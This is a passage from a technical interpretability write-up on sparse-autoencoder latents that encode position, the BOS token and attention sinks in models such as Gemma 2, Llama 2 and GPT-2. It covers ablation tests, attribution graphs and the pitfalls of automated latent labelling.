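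If the count leaves BOS out for latent 3358 too, all 27,000 of its firings were on other tokens, and the near match with 0.78% is a coincidence. If every prompt begins with BOS and the count includes it, only about 2,400 firings were on other tokens. Most of the explanations on Neuronpedia connect latent 14186 with BOS or the start of a text, but BOS could account for less than one percentage point of its 34.9% firing rate.

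If every training context began with BOS, Gemma Scope's SAEs were never trained on activations from the first position, so latent 3358 cannot be a learned BOS latent or first-position latent. The remaining explanations are an off-distribution response, a sink latent learned from later tokens, and a latent for some other property that BOS shares with ordinary tokens.

Its decoder looks nothing like that of latent 6183. The token it promotes most is a newline, with a score of only 0.81, followed by the full stop. BOS comes tenth, at 0.57. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so at such an early layer the list also roughly shows which token embeddings the direction resembles. Newlines and full stops are common sinks, which fits the idea that the latent was learned from delimiters. But they occur far more often than the latent fires, so it can respond to only a small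 fraction of them. The scores are also weak evidence because 40 more layers follow before the model makes a prediction.

The example with a norm of 3,000 may not apply at layer 1 either. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest activations keep growing from layer to layer. If the 9B model does the same, its BOS vector could still have a fairly ordinary norm after the first two blocks, and any accidental firing would more likely come from the vector's unfamiliar direction than from its norm.

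One pass of the model over BOS alone would provide the exact vector that BOS has at the start of every text. Three numbers would then narrow the options considerably:

- the vector's norm, relative to the median for ordinary tokens
- the number of active latents, relative to the usual 69
- the cosine between the vector and latent 3358's encoder direction.

A cosine near 0.03 with thousands of other latents active would suggest that the latent fires on BOS by accident. A cosine of 0.5 with about 70 active latents would suggest that BOS resembles something the latent learned from ordinary text, and the other tokens it fires on might show what that is. For now, it is reasonable to say that latent 3358 fires on BOS, but too strong to call it a "BOS latent".

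### How many have been found

Published counts are rare. The clearest is from Delisle and Tan, who found 62 BOS latents in a Llama 3.1 8B SAE, about 0.4% of its 16,384 latents. Their SAEs included BOS in training, so the count is a poor guide to how many to expect in Llama Scope, which excluded BOS from training. Their tile counts cover more models but are based on decoder direction, not on where the latents fire.

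Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders, which rebuild activations from two or more layers or models with one shared set of latents, on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B. Only 3 to 4% of the 50 most important latents reappeared in another training run, but 83 to 93% did when they removed PC1 from both inputs. Crosscoders therefore seem to have the same unstable latents for very long vectors, though the evidence is indirect because the experiment measured stability and didn't count sink latents.

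No one seems to have published counts of these latents for transcoders, which predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Transcoders would be a good place to look because in many models a single feed-forward block writes most of the massive activation, and a transcoder for that block would have to reproduce it. Gemma Scope includes transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, but in that model the activation builds up over many layers, so its source may be spread across them.

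## Testing what these latents do in the model

A latent can track position closely without affecting anything the model does. The causal mask alone can leave traces of position in the activations, and an SAE may learn a latent for them even if no later block uses them. Testing whether the model relies on the latent requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on attention and predictions.

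### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a latent's contribution to one token's residual-stream vector. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, ablation replaces $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and lets the model continue from there. The usual measure of the effect is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after, which is zero if they are identical. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value $c$ instead, by adding $(c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$. Ablation is the case where $c$ is zero.

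Setting a position latent to zero is often a poor way to test what it does. Turning off GPT-2's latent for positions 40 to 45 at token 43 leaves a vector with almost no position information, which never occurs in normal use, so the model's predictions might change just because the vector is unusual. A better test also turns on the latent for positions 90 to 95 at its usual strength. If the model uses these latents to determine position, heads that attend by position should then behave as if the token came later in the text. For a latent that tracks position within a sentence, one could set it to the value typical of a token 20 places later and check whether a full stop becomes more likely.

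Ablating at BOS has a different problem in suites that left BOS out of training. Suppose a latent fires on BOS by accident, with an activation of 90, although the BOS vector has almost no component along the latent's decoder direction. Subtracting $90\,\mathbf{d}_i$ then removes almost nothing and adds a vector of length 90, which causes any damage to the predictions. Comparing the activation with the projection $\mathbf{d}_i^\top\mathbf{x}$ before the test reveals the problem.

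### How far a change can travel

Because of the causal mask, a change at the first token of a 1,024-token text can affect 1,023 later tokens. A change at token 1,000 can affect only 24, and a change at the last token can affect none.

Attention sinks make the difference larger. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. The head's output is then about 0.2 times the average of the other tokens' values. If an ablation lowers the first token's attention score by 4, its weight drops from 80% to about 7%, and the output becomes 4.7 times as large. The same ablation at an ordinary token with a weight of 0.1% would change the output by about 0.1% at most, if the two value vectors have similar lengths.

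Changing the first token's vector doesn't always have a large effect. Later blocks respond mainly to the vector's direction, and if its norm is 3,000, subtracting a latent's contribution of norm 100 turns it by less than two degrees. The effect is more likely to be large when the latent writes the massive activation itself.

Depth also limits how much a change can affect later tokens, since only the attention blocks above the SAE can pass it on. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) compared the effect of ablating Gemma Scope latents at the ablated token and three tokens later. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the effect three tokens later was 38% of the effect at the ablated token. At layer 24, with one block left, it was 2%.

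### Choosing the token for an ablation

Most latents fire on many tokens, so researchers have to choose where to ablate them. They usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly. But each SAE computes its own activations, so a latent that is otherwise the same in two SAEs can fire most strongly on different tokens. Comparing the two SAEs then mixes differences between them with differences between the tokens.

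To separate the two, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B from the same random start, so that a given latent began with the same direction in all six. One was the standard version. The others had a lower learning rate, a smaller $K$, a different data order, or a decoder held close to its starting directions (in two strengths). Noël then sampled 240 latents that were active in every SAE and ablated them in 384 texts of 512 tokens, at up to six tokens per latent, using two designs:

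- In the per-SAE design, which follows common practice, each SAE chose the tokens where its own version of the latent fired most strongly.
- In the shared design, all six SAEs used the same tokens, ranked by the weakest of the six activations so that the latent fired in every SAE.

On average, a latent's strongest token was the same in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% if each SAE's token were chosen at random from those where the latent fired. For Gemma 3 1B, the figure was 11.3%. The table compares the two designs on the latents with enough shared tokens.

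| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents compared | 93 | 53 |
| Variance due to SAEs disagreeing about particular latents, per-SAE tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same, shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Reliability, per-SAE tokens | 0.738 | 0.634 |
| Reliability, shared tokens | 0.869 | 0.767 |

Reliability here is the expected squared correlation between the latents' effects as measured on one set of SAEs and on another. It rises partly because its denominator includes the disagreement in the rows above, which falls. The fall in disagreement is the main result. The zero means the disagreement was too small to detect.

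The result is better supported for Gemma 2 than for Gemma 3. Ranking tokens by their weakest activation favours those on which the SAEs already agree, so Noël tried a second rule that used the top-ranked tokens from every SAE. Disagreement stayed at 0.0% for Gemma 2 2B but was 6.3% for Gemma 3 1B, where the gain in reliability was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both models are from the same family, and each SAE was trained on only 12 million tokens.

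Matched latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs also often have different strongest tokens. Across 15 pairs of SAEs for the same layer, matched latents had the same strongest token in 30 to 48% of cases. Agreement reached only about 60% even among latents with nearly identical decoder directions. In the six-SAE experiment, using more text lowered agreement from 18.1% with 96 texts to 10.0% with 1,536, because a larger sample contains more tokens that could be the strongest.

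The choice of token also matters within a single SAE. In an earlier analysis of 200 latents, 67.4% of the variance in measured effects was between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE. The token's position in the text, the latent's activation and the rank of that activation together explained only 0.5% of this variance, so a simple correction won't remove it. Reporting the distribution of effects over several tokens is safer than reporting one number.

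Dividing an effect by the size of the change that caused it can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared an SAE's rarest latents with similarly rare latents from an untrained SAE. Subtracting the trained SAE's latents had about 0.7 times the effect of subtracting the untrained SAE's, but about 1.7 times the effect after dividing by the length of the subtracted vector. This is a serious concern at the first token, where activations can be very large.

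These experiments cover latents in general, and their results apply only partly to the ones discussed here. A pure BOS latent fires at the same position in every text, so where it is ablated can't differ much between SAEs. But an effect measured at BOS concerns only the prediction of the first word, and a BOS latent's main effect, if any, should be on later tokens.

Noël also recommends dropping special tokens from pooled statistics, because including position 0 lowered one Gemma Scope SAE's variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5. A study of BOS latents has to score position 0 separately instead of dropping it.

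### The part of the stream that carries the sink signal

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, tested the sink signal in Meta's Llama 2 models by removing groups of directions from the residual stream. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a singular value decomposition of this matrix sorts the stream's directions by how strongly they affect those scores. Cancedda calls the bottom 5% dark (256 of 5,120 directions in Llama 2 13B).

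If $V$ holds the directions to keep as its columns, a filter replaces the vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = VV^\top\mathbf{x}$$

and so deletes everything else. One might expect deleting the dark directions to do little harm. But when Cancedda filtered the output of the feed-forward block in layer 3 (counting from zero), the model predicted text badly until the filter let the darkest 5% through. That block writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the BOS token, which the model erases in the last few layers. The 70B model builds the vector in two steps.

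The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. A random 5% of the directions holds about 5% of the BOS vector's squared norm, while the dark 5% holds nearly all of it, so the dark filter removes far more. Two further tests by Cancedda are more informative:

- Swapping the filtered-out part of each vector with that of the token at the same position in another text leaves BOS unchanged, because its vector is the same in every text. Including the dark directions in the swap made little difference to the predictions.
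- Filtering the BOS vector alone brought back the large loss in performance.

Together, the swapping and filtering experiments suggest that the model needs the dark signal mainly at BOS. They don't rule out a role at other tokens, because swapping gives those tokens a dark signal of ordinary size instead of deleting it, as filtering does.

Filters that kept the dark directions did much less damage. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 of the 13B model, while keeping the dark ones, raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Without the dark directions, the model often started repeating itself. Cancedda suggests that attention heads copy too much from earlier tokens when they can't use the sink.

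Other tokens that attract attention may use different directions. Cancedda studied tokens that received more than 1.8% of later tokens' attention on average. From about layer 13, these tokens had an unusually large dark component, but their vectors were nearly perpendicular to the BOS vector. In the audio-visual speech model described earlier, by contrast, later sinks pointed almost the same way as BOS. The 1.8% cutoff is far below the usual threshold for a sink, so many of these tokens may not be sinks, and Cancedda leaves the question open.

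These results show where to look for SAE latents of this kind in Llama 2, although none of the experiments tested SAE latents. They also explain why a latent could matter a great deal despite having almost no direct effect on the output vocabulary.

### Neurons that switch heads off

A token can also control how much it attends to the sink. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesised that some neurons in GPT-2 switch an attention head off by sending its attention to BOS. This works if BOS contributes little to the head's output. In their GPT-2 Medium model, the vector that the median head copies from BOS was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

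To find candidates, they scored each pair of neuron and head:

$$h = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^\top W_Q^\top \mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's output direction scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix, and $\mathbf{k}_{\text{BOS}}$ is the key of the BOS token. A positive score means the neuron should make the head attend more to BOS. The same formula works for an SAE latent, with its decoder direction in place of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$.

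Gurnee and colleagues then tested the effect of neuron 3594 in layer 4 on head 0 in layer 5 by path ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution only from that head's input. Without the neuron's positive activation, the head attended less to BOS and the norm of its output increased. They used only tokens in the second half of the context, to avoid side effects of short contexts, and show five more examples. The experiment is good evidence for a local mechanism, but it measures the effect on one head's output, not on the model's predictions.

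Their test changes the later token that is attending, and leaves BOS alone. Ablating such a neuron at BOS would miss its role completely.

A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), zeroed all the neurons that recur across separately trained models and found that predictions changed a lot, while zeroing the remaining neurons changed them minimally. This doesn't replicate the result for attention, because it removed neurons with many different roles at once.

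Sun and colleagues speculate that some of their dense latents in Gemma 2 2B carry the sink signal. They ablated the dense subspace to test whether dense latents would form again, but did not test whether the model would lose its sink. These latents fire mostly on ordinary tokens, so if they do carry the sink signal, they more likely affect how much later tokens use the sink than make BOS a sink. Path ablation at those later tokens would test this.

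### The first token in attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model reaches one prediction. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are active transcoder latents, input tokens, reconstruction errors and possible outputs, and an edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Under this definition, BOS contributes nodes like any other token.

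To make the edges exact, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. For a path from the first token to a later one through a single head, the edge is then

$$A_{s\to t} = f_s\,\alpha\,\mathbf{e}_t^\top W_{OV}\,\mathbf{d}_s$$

where $\alpha$ is the frozen attention weight, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the target latent's encoder direction. The formula leaves out normalisation. It includes what the head copies from BOS but not the latent's influence on $\alpha$.

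For a sink, this omits nearly everything of interest. In the earlier example, the head copies almost nothing from the first token, so the edge is close to zero, but removing the latent could make the head's output 4.7 times as large. Freezing normalisation also hides how removing a token's massive activation would return its other coordinates to ordinary size after normalisation. With frozen factors, they stay small.

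Treating attention scores as fixed is a common convention, also used in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, and acknowledge that the graphs often miss latents that matter for attention. Ameisen and colleagues report that their own graphs are essentially useless for many prompts for this reason.

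Leaving the first token's nodes out of a graph loses still more, because a latent's incoming edges no longer add up to its score before the threshold. Deleting BOS from the input is a different step, and it breaks Gemma 2. If a transcoder never trained on BOS, much of what happens at that position may end up in an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show how the sink arose. The software may also blank the BOS position, which is worth checking before treating a missing BOS node as a finding.

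#### Explaining the attention weights

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of what freezing removes. They write the vectors of the attending token $q$ and the attended token $k$ as sums of SAE latents, a constant $\mathbf{b}$ and an error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, then multiply out the attention score:

$$s = \Big(\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i^{(q)}\mathbf{d}_i+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_q\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\mathbf{b}+\sum_j f_j^{(k)}\mathbf{d}_j+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_k\Big)$$

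Each term pairs a component at the attending token with one at the attended token. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the constant at the attending token paired with latents for correct answers, which suggests that those heads attend more to correct answers by default. In a sink, the constant should similarly pair with a BOS latent. If the SAE has no BOS latent, the large terms would involve the error and explain little.

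The method explains a score, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all other tokens. Kamath and colleagues also leave the effect of position for future work. In one of their steering experiments, they had to change about 3 to 10% of heads to alter a prediction. When they froze the attention of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, and they suspect that later heads normally compensate. If changing one head has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a latent does nothing.

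*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) also traces why attention heads attend to particular positions. Either method could be applied to attention sinks.

### A minimal test

The right place to intervene depends on the latent's suspected role.

| Suspected role | Change the latent at | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes position | A random sample of tokens from its whole range | Attention by position, and predictions at that token and later ones |
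| Makes BOS a sink | The first token | Attention to BOS and predictions at later tokens |
| Makes other tokens sinks | Sink tokens, and the same words where they aren't sinks | Attention to those tokens, and predictions after them |
| Controls use of the sink | Later tokens that attend to it | Their own attention to the sink, head output and predictions |

A small study could then follow these steps:

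1. Keep BOS in the input and fix the list of tokens before measuring any effects. Use the same list for every SAE.
2. Ablate the latent at each token, or for a position latent swap in the value for another position. Record the effect at that token, at the next one and over the rest of the text, both raw and divided by the length of the change.
3. Repeat with a random direction of the same length, with an unrelated latent of similar activation, and with the same change at a late, ordinary token.
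4. Run the test once with attention and normalisation recomputed and once with both frozen. The difference estimates how much of the effect passes through them.
5. If the latent has an opposite partner, or shares the reconstruction of BOS with others, remove the whole group as well, since removing one alone can mislead.
6. Repeat on new texts and with an SAE trained from a different random start.

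The random direction is the most important control at the first token, where even a meaningless change can affect the whole text. If the latent's effect is no larger than the random direction's, its catalogue entry should describe only where it fires.

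## Writing and scoring explanations of these latents

In automated labelling, a language model describes a latent from short excerpts of text in which the latent fires. These excerpts are enough to recognise a latent for legal language, but they leave out most of the clues that would identify a position, BOS or sink latent.

### How automated labelling works

The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. It has three steps:

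1. Collect excerpts in which the neuron fires, and record its activation at every token.
2. Show them to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the scorer, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token of some excerpts.

The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $s_t$:

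$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

OpenAI released explanations of 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAEs and made scoring much cheaper. In their detection test, the scorer reads a mixture of excerpts and decides for each one whether the latent fires anywhere in it. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing excerpts, the detection score is

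$$\text{score} = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}$$

where $h$ is the share of firing excerpts that the scorer accepts and $f$ is the share of non-firing excerpts that it wrongly accepts. A related test, fuzzing, marks certain tokens in each excerpt and asks whether the marks are on the right ones. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, detection costs about $588 per 100,000 latents, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper kind of simulation.

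For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing. Random labels scored 0.51 on both.

Gemma Scope 2 uses a form of detection. McDougall and colleagues show the explainer some sequences in which a latent fires and some in which it doesn't. They then give the explanation to a model and ask it to pick out, from a shuffled list, the sequences in which the latent fires. In SAEs from four layers of Gemma 3 1B, denser latents scored slightly lower than rarer ones.

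Newer studies still start from text excerpts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows a protocol from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, in which GPT-4o-mini reads the text around a token where the latent fires, with that token marked. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5.5 such excerpts along with the latent's effects on the output vocabulary.

### A correct label that scores 50%

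Suppose a latent fires on the first four tokens of every context and nowhere else. A labelling program collects ten excerpts where the latent fires and ten from later in the texts, where it doesn't. By coincidence, four of the firing excerpts are legal text but only one of the others is, so the explainer suggests the label "legal text".

A scorer using that label accepts four of the ten excerpts where the latent fires and rejects nine of the ten where it doesn't, so it gets 13 out of 20 right, or 65%.

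The correct label is "the first four tokens of the context". But the scorer sees 20 passages with no indication of where in the context each one came from, so it has to accept them all, reject them all or guess. In each case $h$ and $f$ are about equal, and the score is about 50%.

| Label | Score without positions | Score with positions |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 65% | 65% |
| "The first four tokens of the context" | About 50% | 100% |
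| A random label | About 50% | About 50% |

A program that keeps the highest-scoring label would therefore choose the wrong one, and the correct label would look no better than a random one.

Using more excerpts would expose the wrong label but would not raise the correct label's score. A scorer that guessed at random would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 65% on 20 excerpts is weak evidence for a label. On several hundred new excerpts, legal text would be about equally common in both groups, and the wrong label's score would fall to 50%. The correct label would still score 50%, so the latent would seem to have no explanation.

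The correct label might score a little higher in practice. If every context starts at the beginning of a document, the firing excerpts would contain more titles and opening sentences, which a good scorer might use as a clue. But if the training program packs documents together and cuts them every 1,024 tokens, most contexts begin mid-sentence and that clue mostly disappears.

### What excerpts leave out

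#### Position

Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, and the tokens on which the latent fires can be anywhere in an excerpt. An excerpt from the beginning of a context looks much like one from token 600. They expect their method to do badly on latents that are active over longer contexts, and leave those for future work.

How much this matters depends on the kind of position. If sentences average 20 tokens, most 32-token excerpts contain a sentence boundary, so an explainer could recognise a latent that tracks position within a sentence. The start of a paragraph is more often outside the excerpt, and the start of the context nearly always is.

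Longer excerpts made little difference to average scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests. But that average covers several hundred latents, so a large improvement in the few that track position might barely change it.

The collection step can also miss latents. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 256-token contexts, so a latent that fires only after that point would have no examples. About 15% of the SAE's 131,000 latents never fired, compared with 5% in 1,024-token contexts. But when the text came from a dataset closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% failed to fire in 256-token contexts. Latents that fire only after the first 256 tokens are therefore probably rare in this SAE, perhaps 1,300 at most.

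#### The BOS token

Paulo and colleagues discard BOS activations when they label Gemma's latents, because they had learned that the SAEs were not trained on those activations. This prevents accidental firing on BOS from producing bad labels. But it leaves no examples for a latent that fires only on BOS, and a latent that also fires elsewhere gets a label based only on those other activations. If Neuronpedia's count for latent 3358, discussed earlier, includes BOS, this rule would discard about nine-tenths of that latent's firings.

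McDougall and colleagues don't say whether they masked special tokens when generating explanations for Gemma Scope 2. Even when activations on special tokens are kept, software that converts token IDs back to text often leaves out the tokens themselves, so an explainer might see a strong activation with no token beside it.

#### A representative sample of text

Excerpts that activate a latent can share a topic by chance. If a corpus covers ten topics equally and a latent ignores topic, the probability that at least four of the ten excerpts drawn for it share a topic is about one in eight. Explainers can also pick up on tone, format or grammar, which gives them many more chances to find a false pattern.

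Choosing the strongest activations makes this worse. If the latent's activation at the first token is 10.0 plus up to 0.2 depending on the word there, position accounts for almost all of it. But every context has a first token, so only the small addition affects the ranking. If legal words add slightly more than others, the top ten excerpts could all come from legal text.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. For a latent that responds to buffers and to words such as "Buffy", the label from top examples scored 0.74 on detection, while a label from the full range of activations scored 0.93. But sampling the full range can hide a pattern. For a latent about food, the label from top examples scored 0.89, while the label from a random sample scored 0.54.

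Sun and colleagues showed that labels for latent 7541 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the dense latents that seem to follow the current subject of a text, depend strongly on which examples the explainer sees. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain the latent from five examples at a time. When all five came from one text, the labels were specific, such as a particular band, a series of novels or childhood trauma, and any one of them would seem credible on its own. But the labels became vague, such as lists of related items, when the examples came from different texts.

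### When a latent fires almost everywhere

Detection requires excerpts in which the latent doesn't fire. These are easy to find for a rare latent but hard to find for a dense one. If a latent with density $p$ fired independently at each token, the share of $L$-token excerpts in which it never fired would be $(1-p)^L$.

| Density | 32-token excerpts with no firing | 128-token excerpts with no firing |
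|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 88% |
| 1% | 72% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 35% | 0.0001% | Practically none |

Real firings come in clusters, so excerpts without any are more common than this, but they may be very unusual texts. For example, if a latent fires throughout the first half of every sentence, a 32-token excerpt with no firing has to fit inside the second half of one sentence, so that sentence must be at least 64 tokens long. Sentences of that length are common in contracts and statutes. A label such as "anything except legal text" could then score well, even though the latent tracks position in the sentence.

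Fuzzing suits this latent better, because the scorer can compare marked and unmarked tokens within a sentence. It doesn't help with position in the context, because the excerpt still doesn't show it. A label can also score well on fuzzing if it identifies the right words but not the right contexts. Paulo and colleagues' label for one latent, which described verbs that link a subject to more information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection.

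The research organisation EleutherAI distinguishes labels that are too broad, which include text where the latent does not fire, from labels that are too narrow, which exclude text where it does. Simulation tends to favour broad labels, partly because researchers usually run it only on excerpts where the latent fires. A vague label such as "common words" could score reasonably well for a dense latent.

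Dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 scored slightly lower, but these problems make the reason unclear. Dense latents might be harder to understand, the classification task might be harder for them, or more of them might depend on position. If the SAEs in that comparison also had the penalty that removed latents above 10% density, the result doesn't cover the densities at which the Gemma 2 2B study found its sentence and paragraph trackers. A fairer comparison would use fuzzing as well as detection, and match the non-firing excerpts for topic and length.

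### Latent 14186

A latent's public label can depend a lot on which language model writes it. For latent 14186, in the SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists nine explanations, all made with the same labelling method but different language models. GPT-4o-mini wrote "references to legal or structured standards and their implications". The other eight, from models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and three versions of Claude, describe the start of a text, sequence or sentence, and most of them mention the BOS token.

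An automated account requested the legal label, while a user requested the other eight. *SAEExplainer* (2026) notes that Neuronpedia's default explanations come from GPT-4o-mini, so many entries probably have only that model's label. The runs may have used different excerpts, so the choice of model might not be the only reason the labels disagree.

Agreement among the eight explainers doesn't make their explanation complete either. BOS can account for less than one percentage point of the latent's 34.9% density. If sentences average 20 tokens, firing on the first word of every sentence would add about five percentage points. BOS and first words together would then account for about a sixth of the latent's firings. The explainers were probably given its strongest activations, and the strongest of those may well be on BOS. Their agreement would then be good evidence about the strongest activations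 but weak evidence about the rest.

The latent's direct effect on the output doesn't suggest a label either. According to Neuronpedia, its direction lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary, by 0.15 to 0.80 per unit of activation. Lowering all scores equally wouldn't change the model's predictions, so only the differences matter. The tokens it lowers least include Swedish and Finnish words, and those it lowers most include German words in an old spelling.

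Latent 14186 resembles the latents in the same layer that Sun and colleagues call nullspace latents, whose encoders lie partly in directions with little direct effect on predictions. Those latents also promote tokens that make no obvious sense together, and their firing patterns are hard to interpret. A simple test of the resemblance would be to measure how much of latent 14186's encoder lies in those directions. For now, a fair catalogue entry would be that, according to several explainers, the latent fires strongly on BOS, and that most of its activity is unexplained.

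### Explainers that run tests or read the weights

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve labels by having a language model test them. The system proposes several explanations for a latent, writes new sentences to test each one, measures the latent's activations and revises the explanations. Neuronpedia labeled one latent in Qwen3-4B as negative contractions ending in "n't". The system found that the latent didn't activate on "won't" or "don't" and narrowed the label to "can't".

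Han and colleagues measure generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a label that activate the latent at more than half its peak activation in its top examples. They also measure predictive accuracy, a simulation score on new excerpts. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B, where GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods.

| Layer | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, *SAGE* | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, *SAGE* |
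|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The improvement in generative accuracy is large, but each row covers only ten latents. The measure also fails for the invented latent. Every sentence in a new context has a first token, so any label, such as "legal text" or "recipes", would have a generative accuracy of 100%.

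A latent that fires at positions 40 to 45 has the opposite problem. The additional tests the system requests are sentences of 3 to 10 words, which are too short to reach position 40, so every label would fail, including the correct one. Han and colleagues ask for at least one control on which the latent should not fire, and a non-legal sentence would quickly disprove the label "legal text". But to find the right label, the system would have to put the same sentence after different amounts of other text.

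*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) explains latents without using excerpts. It inserts a latent's decoder direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe it. The model can then describe latents it didn't see in training, including latents from unseen SAEs. Most of the tests used Gemma models and Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. In principle, the method could work well for structural latents, since a latent's decoder direction is the same wherever it fires.

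However, the training targets are filtered explanations from Neuronpedia. If those explanations describe a position latent as "legal text", the fine-tuned model may learn to make the same mistake. If the filter removes latents with poor scores, the training set may contain few structural labels. *SAEExplainer* also begins its training with Neuronpedia's default explanations. Both methods measure success partly by comparison with existing explanations or scores, so they could improve on average without getting better at explaining these latents.

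*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes a test in which a model looks for the one excerpt where the latent doesn't fire among others where it does. Because the test uses no explanation, it doesn't penalise a latent for a badly written one. But with position hidden, no excerpt would stand out for the invented latent, and the result would be close to chance.

### Better labels for structural latents

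Structural latents are those that respond to position, special tokens or a token's role as an attention sink. A labelling program can label them much better with little extra effort.

#### Show positions to the explainer and the scorer

Each excerpt could begin with a line such as "tokens 1 to 32 of 1,024; starts with BOS", followed by the distance from the last line break. Both the explainer and the scorer need this information. If only the explainer had it, it would produce correct labels that the scorer then rejects.

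Paulo and colleagues use about 17,000 input tokens to score a latent on 100 excerpts. Ten more tokens per excerpt would increase that total by about 6%. None of the labelling methods above appears to supply positions in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how much doing so would help.

Explainers may see false patterns in the positions. Scoring each label twice, once with positions shown and once with them hidden, would help detect this. In the invented case, the correct label's score rises from 50% to 100% when positions are shown, while the score for "legal text" stays at 65%. Taking the non-firing excerpts from other parts of the same documents as the firing ones would also help, because topic then couldn't distinguish the two groups.

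#### Plot firing by position

Plotting a latent's firing rate against token position doesn't require a language model to write an explanation. For the invented latent, the plot would show a rate of 100% at the first four positions and zero afterwards, which is clearer than a list of excerpts. This remedy also has better evidence, because plots like this revealed the position latents in GPT-2. The plot should include average activation as well, since a latent may fire at every position but more strongly at some. Separate plots against distance from the last full stop and the last line break would cover latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph.

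#### Run rule-based tests first

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents with simple numerical rules before considering what text might explain them. Their Spearman test for position was one of six:

| Type of latent | Rule |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder's norm in ten directions with little direct effect on predictions |
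| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most begin with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Firing is predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |

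These tests give reproducible numbers and don't depend on which explainer is popular. Some latents passed more than one test, and a catalogue can list every result instead of choosing one category. The rules don't cover BOS or sink latents, which need the tests described earlier.

A labelling program could run such rules on every latent and give the explainer the results along with the excerpts. This would be safer than skipping the explainer whenever a latent matches one, because some latents depend on both position and meaning.

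#### Describe effects as well as causes

OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. In both cases, a description of the text it fires on would be "full stops".

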